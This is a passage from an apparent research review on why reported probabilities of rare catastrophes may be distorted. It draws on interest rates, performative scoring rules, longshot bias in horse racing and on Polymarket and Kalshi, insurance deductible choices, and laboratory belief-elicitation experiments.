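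The argument is most useful for large effects. In the formula, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, and a risk of 1% adds one point. But if θ is 2, expecting half a percentage point more growth also adds one point, so we could not tell from a high rate whether investors expected faster growth or extinction. If the 1% risk applied to only one year out of thirty, it would add about 0.03 points to the yearly rate on a thirty-year loan.

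Interest rates also depend on how much people would value money in each case. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain valuable to them even when they are rich, and they would have more reason to save. The risk of a disaster short of extinction can also lower interest rates. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster next year that makes money worth ten times as much, and that borrowers would still repay. The expected value of a dollar next year rises by 0.9%, so people save more and the interest rate falls by about 0.9 points. An extinction risk of the same size raises the rate by 0.1 points. Unless we know which kind of disaster investors fear, we cannot tell whether their fear raises or lowers the rate.

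Investors who believed in the risk also might not push rates up. Someone who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still spend the money. If they don't, she loses money every year until the catastrophe, and gains nothing afterwards from having been right.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of catastrophe may also lead people to prevent it. The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. If the forecaster can influence the event, a proper scoring rule can reward her for stating a probability she doesn't believe.

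Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the government does nothing and 0.1% if it takes precautions, and that it takes them only if the forecaster reports at least 1%. No honest report is possible, because any report below 1% leaves the chance at 1%, while a report of 1% or more lowers it to 0.1%. Under the quadratic score, reporting 1% earns her an average of 0.9989 of the maximum payment, and any lower report earns at most about 0.9901. So she reports 1%, even though she knows that her report will lower the chance to 0.1%.

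The response can also be gradual. Suppose the chance would be 0.1% if she reported zero, and each percentage point in her report lowers it by 0.02 percentage points. She could then report honestly by saying 0.098%, because the chance would also be 0.098%. But her average payment is highest if she reports 1.06%, which lowers the actual chance to 0.079%. Exaggerating more than tenfold makes the catastrophe slightly less likely, and this raises her payment because an event closer to impossible is easier to predict. Near zero, the penalty for exaggerating is so small that this gain outweighs it.

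The exaggeration does some good here, but the same incentive can reward a forecaster for causing harm. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and a forecast of certain failure would start a run that guarantees it. An honest forecaster who says 10% earns 0.91 of the top payment on average. If she says 100%, she causes the failure and earns the full payment. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules do not deter this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does.

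Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider forecasts that can influence the event being predicted. They define an honest forecast as one that the forecaster still believes after she has made it. For a yes-or-no event, they show that if her influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring her best report as close to an honest forecast as the researcher likes. No scoring rule can do this with more than two outcomes, so this remedy fails for a researcher who wants one forecast covering several kinds of catastrophe. The researcher could instead ask for two probabilities, one with precautions and one without. But the government will either take the precautions or not, so the researcher can score only one of the two answers against the outcome.

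## Betting and insurance data

Horse races avoid most of the problems with bets on catastrophes. The result arrives within minutes, winners can collect, and a race hardly changes what money is worth to the people betting on it. There are also enough races for researchers to measure how often horses at given odds win and compare that with the price of bets on unlikely winners.

In 1949 R. M. Griffith reported that American bettors staked too much on horses that were unlikely to win and too little on the likely winners. As a result, bets on unlikely outcomes return less per dollar than bets on likely ones, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured it using about 5.6 million of the 6.4 million starts by horses in US races from 1992 to 2001, leaving out races with problems in the data. Bets at odds of 100/1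 or longer, which earn at least $100 per $1 staked if the horse wins, lost about 61% of the money staked. Bets on random horses lost 23%, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. The pattern was much the same in Australia, in Britain and in American studies going back to Griffith's. The few exceptions include about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan.

Part of the 61% loss goes to the racetrack, which kept between 15% and 22% of the money staked in these races. If bets on a horse at exactly 100/1 lose 61% on average, the horse wins about 0.39% of the time, or once in 260 races. If the track keeps 18%, odds of 100/1 would be fair for a horse with a 0.81% chance. Bettors therefore price this chance at about twice its real size. This is the same kind of error as pricing a 1-in-1,000 chance at 1%, but much smaller.

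### Why win bets fit two explanations

Bettors might know that longshots rarely win and back them anyway because they value a large prize out of proportion to its size, which economists call risk-love. Or they might value the prize in proportion to its size but treat the chance of winning as larger than it is. Snowberg and Wolfers show that data from bets on who will win fit both explanations equally well.

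In both models a typical bettor is indifferent between all the horses in a race, because otherwise money would move to the better bets and change the odds. Suppose a horse wins with probability *p* and has odds of *O*/1. For the risk-lover, let *U*(*O*) be the value of winning, on a scale where losing the stake is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1. Indifference then requires

*p* × *U*(*O*) = 1, so *U*(*O*) = 1/*p*.

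The bettor who distorts probabilities values money at face value but acts as though the chance were *π*(*p*). A winning $1 bet pays back *O* + 1 dollars, so

*π*(*p*) × (*O* + 1) = 1, so *π*(*p*) = 1/(*O* + 1).

Race records supply a single curve, which relates odds to how often horses win. The risk-love and misperception models each have one unknown function, which a researcher can always choose to fit the whole curve. For example, horses at 100/1 win 0.39% of their races. Ignoring the track's cut, the risk-love model explains a bet on such a horse by assuming that the bettor values collecting $101 about 260 times as much as keeping the $1 stake. The misperception model assumes that the bettor treats the 0.39% chance as 0.99%. Data from more races would make the curve more precise but would not favor either model.

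Risk-love also covers motives that have little to do with money. If a bettor enjoys boasting about a win at long odds, or gets a thrill from holding the ticket, the odds will be the same as if he valued the prize more.

A love of risk raises the price a person will pay for a longshot but lowers the probability the same person would report for it under a quadratic score. A correction for risk attitude estimated from racetrack bets would therefore push forecasts scored that way in the wrong direction.

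### Bets on the first two or three finishers

Snowberg and Wolfers used compound bets to distinguish between the models. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. The researchers fitted each model to the win bets alone and then used it to predict the prices of the compound bets.

Let *a* be the odds that horse A wins, and let *b* be the odds that B comes second if A wins. In the risk-love model, only the overall chance of the exacta matters. That chance is the product of the two separate chances, so the exacta odds *E* satisfy

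*U*(*E*) = *U*(*a*) × *U*(*b*).

In the other model, the bettor distorts each chance separately and multiplies the results, which gives

*E* + 1 = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1).

Suppose A's win odds are 4/1 and B's are 9/1. In the model with distorted probabilities, bettors act as though A has a 20% chance of winning and B has 10%. No odds are displayed for second place, so Snowberg and Wolfers first assumed that bettors treat the race for second as a new race among the remaining horses. If A wins, B has 10 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 12.5%, which corresponds to odds of 7/1. The formula gives 5 × 8 − 1 = 39, so the exacta should pay 39/1. If B wins, A has 20 of the remaining 90 points, which corresponds to 3.5/1. The formula gives 10 × 4.5 − 1 = 44, so the reverse exacta should pay 44/1. The quinella covers both orders and should pay about 20/1. The average odds in the data were 39/1,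 44/1 and 20/1, respectively.

The risk-love model predicts shorter odds for the two exactas, because they are riskier than bets on either horse to win and a risk-lover will accept worse odds on a riskier bet. With the simple risk-loving curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to the win bets, the exactas should pay only about 33/1 and 36/1.

The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of the actual price of the bet.

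| Bet | Number of bets | Error, risk-love | Error, distorted probabilities | Share of bets where distorted probabilities came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The assumption about second place is not quite right, because a favorite that loses may have been injured and finished far back. When Snowberg and Wolfers instead estimated the chances for second and third from race results, the errors were 33.7% versus 24.4% for exactas, 37.7% versus 33.8% for quinellas, and 98.0% versus 49.0% for trifectas.

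They also used each model to work out, from the exacta and quinella odds, which of the top two horses had won. Over 60,288 races, the distorted-probability model's predictions were positively correlated with the actual results, and the risk-love model's were negatively correlated. The negative correlation arises because the records give odds only for the winning exacta. The risk-love model attributes much of those odds to bettors' taste for risk, so it underestimates the chance of the order that occurred. For example, when a 4/1 horse beats a 9/1 horse, the recorded exacta odds are 39/1, and the model gives the 4/1 horse a 44% chance of having finished ahead. When the 9/1 horse wins, the recorded odds are 44/1, and the model gives the 4/1 horse a 63% chance, so it favors the losing horse in both cases.

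This is good evidence that risk-love isn't the whole explanation. The evidence for the alternative is weaker, since its predictions were still off by a quarter or more. Snowberg and Wolfers note that neither model explains prices well at long odds, the odds most like those of a catastrophe.

### What the compound bets leave open

Snowberg and Wolfers call their preferred explanation "misperceptions", but they concede that the curve *π*(*p*) can also describe a preference over gambles. The test can distinguish a distorted value of money from a distorted treatment of probability, but it cannot show whether bettors distort probabilities because their beliefs are wrong or because they weight probabilities when choosing bets.

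The test also assumes that bettors do not combine the stages of a compound bet. If they worked out the overall chance of an exacta and then distorted that single number, a 2% exacta would cost the same as a bet on a horse with a 2% chance of winning. The risk-love model predicts the same thing, so the test could not distinguish the two explanations. The results therefore count against misperception of the overall chance as well as against risk-love. Snowberg and Wolfers defend their assumption by citing laboratory evidence that people often fail to combine stages. A researcher could run the same comparison on a language model's choices.

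How much people overweight a rare event depends on whether they judge it as a whole or in stages. Prelec's weighting curve fits the racetrack win bets closely with α = 0.928, which implies much less distortion than the 0.65 in the earlier scoring-rule examples. Extended to a 1-in-1,000 event, the curve gives a weight of 0.25%. If a person instead treats the event as three steps, each with a 10% chance, and distorts each one separately, the weight is 0.15%.

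Other researchers have tried to separate the explanations using win bets alone, which requires further assumptions about the bettors. Snowberg and Wolfers summarize Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié's study of British races (2000) as favoring distorted perceptions and Amit Gandhi's (2007) as favoring preferences. But Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, describe Jullien and Salanié as finding little evidence of probability weighting. The win-only studies add little to the evidence from compound bets, because their results depend on the assumptions and researchers disagree about what one of them found.

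### Prices that nobody believes

A favorite-longshot bias can also arise when every bettor reasons correctly and has no taste for risk. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2010) developed this explanation for pool betting, where the odds depend only on each horse's share of the money.

Suppose two horses look equally good, and each bettor gets a private tip that is right 60% of the time and stakes $1 on the horse it names. If ten people bet and $6 goes on horse A, four tips for A cancel the four for B and two are left over. Each leftover tip multiplies the odds in A's favor by 1.5, so A's chance of winning is 69%. If a hundred people bet and $60 goes on A, twenty tips are left over, and A's chance is above 99.9%. In both cases, the betting odds imply a 60% chance for A and 40% for B. The longshot, B, is therefore overpriced, since its chance is actually 31% in the small pool and below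 0.1% in the large one.

Every bettor in this example made sensible use of a single tip. The 40% results from how the pool divides money, and no bettor has to believe it. Snowberg and Wolfers group this explanation with the misperceptions that their test favored, so their results do not rule it out.

### Polymarket

Online prediction markets offer contracts on elections, wars, prices and sports. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held the contract until the outcome was known.

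The size and even the direction of the bias depended on how the purchases were averaged. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. For example, an election is one event with a separate contract for each candidate.

| Weighting | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| By money spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
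| Every event equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, which pulls down the average over contracts. They did worse still in the events where people spent the most on them, which pulls down the average over money. The interval for the average over money is wide because a few upsets can change the result, since a contract bought for 1 cent returns 99 times its cost if it wins.

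The large percentage losses come from small errors in probability. Buyers of longshots paid 1.17 cents on average for contracts that paid out about 0.94% of the time. That price was about a quarter too high, though the interval for the error includes zero. When every contract counts equally, contracts below 10 cents paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Their average return was still negative because an error of a given size costs a buyer proportionally more at 1 cent than at 9 cents. So a heavy loss on longshots does not show that a typical low price greatly overstates the chance of a payout.

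The bias also varied by subject. In politics, longshots lost 16% when contracts were weighted equally and 46% when weighted by money spent. In cryptocurrency, they lost 15% and 13%, respectively. In sports they gained under both methods, although neither gain was clearly different from zero. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that if people generally misjudged small chances, the bias should appear in sports too. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found a larger error among favorites than among longshots. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 cents too expensive, while longshots were at most about 1 cent too expensive.

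Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for risk-love by identifying the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on them, against 20.3% for everyone else. They conclude that no distinct group of longshot-lovers bears the losses. But this is weak evidence against risk-love, because people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return, whatever their reason for buying it.

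If the information-based explanation is right, the bias should be larger when more people bet. On Polymarket, bets on longshots lost 29% in the quarter of cases with the most previous trading, and between 4% and 7% in the other quarters. This fits the explanation, but Polymarket traders can see the current price and respond to it, so the reasoning about betting pools may not apply to them.

### Kalshi

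*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a much stronger bias on Kalshi, a US exchange with similar contracts. It used about 314,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025, weighted equally. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of what they paid, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small profits. The average loss across all contracts was about 20%. The bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts and showed no clear trend with trading volume in the rest, which does not match the Polymarket result.

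Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Both groups did badly on cheap contracts, but takers did worse, as they paid higher prices and the exchange's fees. On Polymarket, longshot buyers who accepted an offer also lost more than those who posted one. Their losses were 31% and 3.5% respectively with contracts weighted equally, and 22% and 18% when weighted by money spent. The cost of buying immediately therefore accounts for part of the apparent exaggeration in these probabilities.

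Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about the chances and choose whether to be makers or takers. Disagreement alone could not reproduce the data, because makers would then profit most on the cheapest contracts, where in fact they lose. The model fitted only when the average belief was also somewhat too close to 50%. If the true chance is *p*, the average belief in the model is

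*p* + β(0.5 − *p*),

and values of β between 0.06 and 0.12 fitted best. The researchers call this bias modest, and for ordinary chances it is: with β = 0.09, a 30% chance becomes 31.8%. But a chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes 4.6%, which is 46 times too high. The prices alone cannot justify that figure. The researchers fitted the model to average returns in bands about 10 cents wide, and the result for 1 in 1,000 comes almost entirely from the straight line they chose.

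### How a 1-in-1,000 chance comes to cost a cent

A very low price can overstate an event's probability even if most traders know the true chance. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's prices were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99. A contract on a 1-in-1,000 event could not trade below 1 cent, so its price, read as a probability, would be at least 1%.

Traders who think the price is too high also have little reason to correct it. A trader who thinks the event has a 0.1% chance can pay 99 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen, and expect to gain 0.9 cents before fees. If the contract lasts a year, the trader would do better with a savings account, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. If savings earn 5%, a 99.9% chance of receiving $1 in a year is worth 95.1 cents today, so the price of the rare event can reach 4.9 cents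 before betting against it earns more than saving. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price that high, though this does not explain why they would pay it. Bürgi and colleagues note that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) similarly attributed overpriced longshots on an earlier exchange to the delay before contracts pay out.

If delay matters, the bias should grow with the time left before the outcome, and Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that it does. Using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, Le fitted a straight line between the log-odds implied by prices and the log-odds of what happened. A slope of 1 means prices are neither too close to 50% nor too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. For politics more than a month ahead, it was 1.73. Based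 on the slope alone, a political contract priced at 5 cents that far ahead would pay out only about 0.6% of the time.

Extending the same slope to a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a price of 1.8 cents. This is the closest any of this market evidence comes to a tenfold exaggeration, and it concerns distant political events, which resemble catastrophes more than horse races do. But Le excluded prices below 5 cents, so 1.8 cents is an extrapolation. The slope also combines every cause of mispricing, including the delay, so it does not isolate traders' beliefs.

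Present-day compound bets are no more decisive. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 12,639 trades in Kalshi parlays, which pay out only if several outcomes in different games occur. For parlays of two to four outcomes, the typical price almost equaled the product of the separate prices. For ten outcomes, it was 1.22 times the product. If bettors distorted each chance separately, as Snowberg and Wolfers' winning model assumes, the parlay price would equal the product, because each separate price would already include its distortion. But accurate, risk-neutral traders would produce the same result, and the separate prices in this sample were accurate. Moshrefi's data cannot show whether the higher relative price of long parlays reflects a taste for lottery-like prizes, a distortion of the overall chance, a markup by sellers or some other cause.

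### Insurance deductibles

Insurance choices involve unlikely losses, so they are closer to catastrophes than bets on unlikely prizes are. Barseghyan and colleagues studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose deductibles, the amounts it would pay before the insurance covered the rest, for car collisions, other damage to the car and damage to the home. The researchers used more than a million yearly records to estimate each household's chance of making a claim, which averaged 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other damage to the car and 8.4% for damage to the home.

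Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim each year. Lowering its deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves it $25 a year on average. If the household will pay up to $55 a year for the lower deductible, it may be treating the 5% chance as 11%, or it may know the chance and dislike large losses enough to pay that much.

Choices from a menu with more than two deductibles can separate these two explanations. If the household treats 5% as 11% and values every dollar equally, it will pay up to $27.50 to lower the deductible again, from $500 to $250, which is half as much for half the reduction. If dislike of large losses explains the whole $55, the household will pay less than half as much for the second reduction, because the first has already removed the worst of the loss. With constant absolute risk aversion, it would pay only about $19.

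Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for both causes and found that distorted probabilities generally had the larger effect. Households acted as though a 2% chance were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. The exaggeration was proportionally larger for rarer losses, but the data do not include chances as low as 1 in 1,000, and the shape of the estimates makes any extrapolation unsafe. A curve that the same researchers later based on these results gives 6.2% for a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 6.1% for an event that cannot happen.

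They also concede that the households may have known their chances of making a claim but weighted them differently when deciding, or may have misjudged those chances, since nobody had told them what the chances were.

### Telling weighting from misperception

*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to separate probability weighting from risk misperception. The method can work when people face several possible losses and can change which of them would cost the most. It cannot work when a person faces a single loss that either happens or doesn't, because weighting and misperception then have the same effect on every choice.

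Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a car claim and a 5% chance of a home claim, and ignores the chance of having both. If it misperceives each chance as 11%, it will pay 11 cents to lower either deductible by a dollar, no matter which deductible is larger.

If the household knows the chances but weights them, it matters how the losses rank by size. In rank-dependent utility, the weight on the worst outcome depends only on that outcome's probability, and here it is 11%. The two losses together have a 10% chance, which gets a weight of 16%, so the smaller loss gets the remaining 5%. The household will pay up to 11 cents per dollar to lower its larger deductible but only 5 cents to lower the smaller one. The weights swap if the smaller deductible becomes the larger one, which pushes the household towards choosing the same deductible for both policies.

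The researchers simulated 5,000 households of each type. The correlation between a household's two deductibles was 0.70 when households weighted the chances and 0.05 when they misperceived them. The researchers then fitted the misperception model to the choices of the households that weighted the chances, to test whether different beliefs or attitudes to money could produce the same choices. The best-fitting version gave a correlation of only 0.03.

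These households were simulated, so the results show that the method could work, but not which explanation is true. Real customers may also choose matching deductibles because an agent suggested them or because $500 is easy to remember, and either would look like probability weighting. The method also requires several related choices from each person, but a forecaster who states a single probability for a catastrophe makes only one.

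Another approach is to measure probability weighting using gambles with known odds, then test whether it predicts people's other choices. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) gave a representative sample of households a set of lotteries with real payments. On average, people gave small chances too much weight. Those who overweighted them most held less diversified investments and tended to pick stocks with a small chance of a very large gain. In an earlier version of the study, Dimmock and colleagues concluded that these choices reflected preferences rather than a poor understanding of probability or finance. Their results make it harder to treat every overpriced longshot as a mistaken belief. They do not show how much of the gap between 2% and 8% in the insurance data comes from weighting, because the insurance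 choices came from a different group of people.

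## Laboratory experiments with people

Bettors and insurance customers had to judge the odds for themselves, so their choices could reflect wrong beliefs. In a laboratory, a researcher can tell people that an event has a 20% chance and then ask them how likely it is. A participant who was listening believes 20%, so if she reports 30%, the cause must be the payment, her attitude to risk or confusion about the task.

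### Correcting reports with known chances

*A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Theo Offerman and three colleagues, uses known chances to correct people's reports about events with unknown chances. The researcher first records what a person reports for a range of known chances under the quadratic score. This gives a curve from beliefs to reports, which the researcher uses to infer beliefs from later reports. If the person reports 20% for a dice roll that has a 5% chance, and also 20% for a fall in a share price, the researcher concludes that the person believes the price has a 5% chance of falling. The researcher doesn't need to measure the person's utility function or weighting curve, because the method assumes that they distort both reports in the same way.

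*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, gives the script of an experiment with 93 participants. Participants saw graphs of real share prices from January to June of an unnamed year. For each of 100 graphs, they gave the probability that the price on December 31 lay in a marked range. They then gave probabilities for 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as "the outcome is in the range 01-25". In one version, one randomly chosen answer determined a participant's pay, which could reach €20. In the other two versions, all 120 answers counted, so each was worth at most 17 cents. In one of these, participants were asked for "a number", and the word "probability" was avoided.

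The dice statements had chances of 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, so an accurate person would have answered 50% for 5% of them. Participants answered 50% about three times as often, 15.3% of the time. The curve cannot correct these answers, because a range of beliefs can lead to a report of 50%.

For rare catastrophes, the problem is that the curve has no points between zero and 5%. Kothiyal and colleagues illustrate the method with a person who has square-root utility and Prelec weighting with α = 0.65. By calculation, she would report 20% for a known chance of 5%, and 3.9% for a catastrophe that she believes has a 0.1% chance. If the researcher fills the gap with a straight line from zero to the 5% point, her 3.9% is corrected to about 1%, which is still ten times what she believes.

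Reports also bunch near zero because, as in Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment, participants could answer only in whole percentages. A risk-neutral person would report zero whether they believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. A researcher could allow decimals and add rarer known chances, such as drawing one marked ball from a thousand. But the quadratic score's penalty for errors at such low probabilities is so small that participants would have little reason to choose their decimals carefully.

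The correction depends on two further assumptions that are doubtful for catastrophes. The first is that a person's beliefs in an event and in its opposite add up to 100%. Offerman and colleagues needed this assumption to complete the lower half of the curve, because the usual quadratic score never pays more for the outcome she called less likely. The bonus payment described earlier avoids this problem, but Kothiyal and colleagues did not test it on people. The second assumption is that she treats a chance she has judged for herself like the chance of a dice roll, yet many people dislike betting on unknown chances. Kothiyal and colleagues note that decision theorists disagree about whether this dislike is part of belief or attitude. Either way, it still affects the corrected probability.

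### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui try to make the correction unnecessary in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). Under their rule, a forecaster wins either a fixed prize, say $8, or nothing, and her report *r* affects only her chance of winning. Once the outcome is known, the researcher calculates her squared error, which is (1 − *r*)² if the event happened and *r*² if it didn't, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. She wins if her squared error is smaller than the random number.

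Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. These are the formulas of the quadratic score, now used as chances instead of amounts of money, so her overall chance of winning is highest when she reports her belief. Her expected utility is

*u*($0) + [*u*($8) − *u*($0)] × overall chance of winning.

Her utility for amounts between $0 and $8 does not affect her report, because she can never receive them. The forecaster with square-root utility who reported 0.79% under the quadratic score would report her actual belief, 0.1%. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle more generally, using a proper scoring rule to set the odds of receiving the larger of two rewards.

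The rule still assumes that a person prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. It also assumes that she reduces compound chances to simple ones. She must multiply her chance of winning in each case by the probability of that case, add the two results, and judge her report by the total. (The problem of a prize that is worth more or less after a catastrophe also remains.)

Probability weighting does not distort a respondent's report if she applies it to the total probability, since she still wants that total to be as high as possible. But if she weights the chance of the catastrophe first, as bettors may do with the stages of a compound bet, the full distortion returns, and with the Prelec curve she again reports 1.1% for a belief of 0.1%. The older remedy of fitting the payment to each person's utility function has a similar weakness. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision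 weights* (Carvalho, 2015) shows that someone who weights probabilities will still misreport.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic score. Each of their participants used both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each participant only one rule and found that the results held.

### What happens when people see the incentives

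A scoring rule can outperform the quadratic score and still lead people to misreport their beliefs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer selected a red or a blue urn. Participants saw on a screen that the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and then had to state that chance, so they only needed to repeat the number. They did this ten times for a chance of winning $8 under the binarized rule.

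Each group of about 60 people heard that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they heard about the payment.

| Information about the payment | Wrong reports, all chances | Wrong reports, chances other than 50% | Wrong in the direction of 50%, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
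| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the procedure without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Full information made reports much less accurate. Only 15% of the people who had it gave the right answer all ten times, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy was best. The errors averaged 17 percentage points.

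The numbers on the screen show why people might move towards the middle. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70% instead, her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%, but the screen didn't show the overall chance. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

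The same trade looks even better for a rare event. If a forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance but reports 1%, her chance of winning rises from 0.2% to 2% if the catastrophe happens and falls from 99.9999% to 99.99% if it doesn't.

The calculator worked out the overall chance for participants, so it should have removed errors in combining chances. Danz and colleagues use it to roughly break down the wrong reports at chances other than 50%. They attribute about 38% to the task itself, since that many remained when people knew nothing about the numbers, 25% to failure to combine the chances, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. People may, for example, want a decent chance of winning in either case. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported, which doesn't fit the old explanation that reports near the middle come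 from risk aversion.

Danz and colleagues also ran a test without the forecasting task. They showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers, told them that the first chance in the pair would apply with probability 20%, and asked them to pick a pair. Half chose a pair that was more even than the one with the highest overall chance of winning, and another fifth chose one that was less even. At most 30% picked the best pair.

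Another group started with no numbers and learned their chances of winning only after each round. This feedback made them less accurate, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. For chances other than 50%, 27.5% of reports in the last two rounds were too extreme, and only 8.7% erred towards 50%. Danz and colleagues count the result as further evidence that information pulls reports towards the middle, but the direction of these errors doesn't support that.

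The size of the effect for a 1-in-1,000 event is uncertain because the lowest known chance in the experiment was 20%. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29% of the way to 50% when the chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If reports also moved 29% of the way when the chance was 0.1%, the average report would be about 14.5%, which is implausible. Later in each round, participants saw balls drawn from the selected urn and updated their answers. When the balls made it certain which urn had been selected, 84.5% of answers were exactly 0% or 100%. The movement towards 50% must therefore weaken somewhere between 20% and zero, but the experiment does not show where.

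The effect also appears with the quadratic score and when people have to estimate the chances themselves. With the quadratic score, 39.2% of reports at chances other than 50% were wrong when people saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Danz and colleagues also asked students how likely they were to have come first in a four-person arithmetic contest. When students weren't shown numbers for the payment, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were shown the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who explained the incentives in full would therefore have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

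Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the middle. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis included no new participants.

### Paid and unpaid reports

If payment can make reports worse, researchers might do just as well by paying a flat fee and asking people what they think. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared unpaid reports with the binarized rule and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. In the latter, a person states a probability and the computer draws one at random. If the drawn number is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that probability of winning. Otherwise, she wins if the event happens. Overstating the probability can only hurt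 her, because she may bet on the event when the ticket would have been better.

Neither the binarized rule nor the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method improved average accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, reports that errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than in unpaid reports. Errors were also larger under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but less systematic. Participants found both methods harder and took longer over them. People who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but their skill didn't help under the binarized rule. These results are compatible with Hossain and Okui's finding, since they compared their rule with the quadratic score, not unpaid reports. An earlier review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), *Experimental methods*, also concluded that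 the biases from complex methods seemed about as serious as those from unpaid reports.

This is mildly reassuring for readers of expert surveys, because it suggests that a lack of payment doesn't by itself make a stated probability worthless. But the participants had nothing to gain by misstating the chance of a red urn. Experts have an audience when they state the chance of a catastrophe, which may give them a reason to misstate it. The experiments don't show that unpaid reports stay accurate under those conditions.

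The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method would not help much with rare events either. A person who believes the probability is 0.1% but states 1% is worse off only if the computer draws a number between the two, which happens less than 1% of the time. Her average loss is half what it would be under the binarized rule.

### Does a worse outcome raise the stated probability?

People don't care which urn a computer picks, but they might state a higher probability for a catastrophe simply because it would be so bad. This is difficult to test outside the laboratory because severe events also differ from mild ones in frequency and news coverage.

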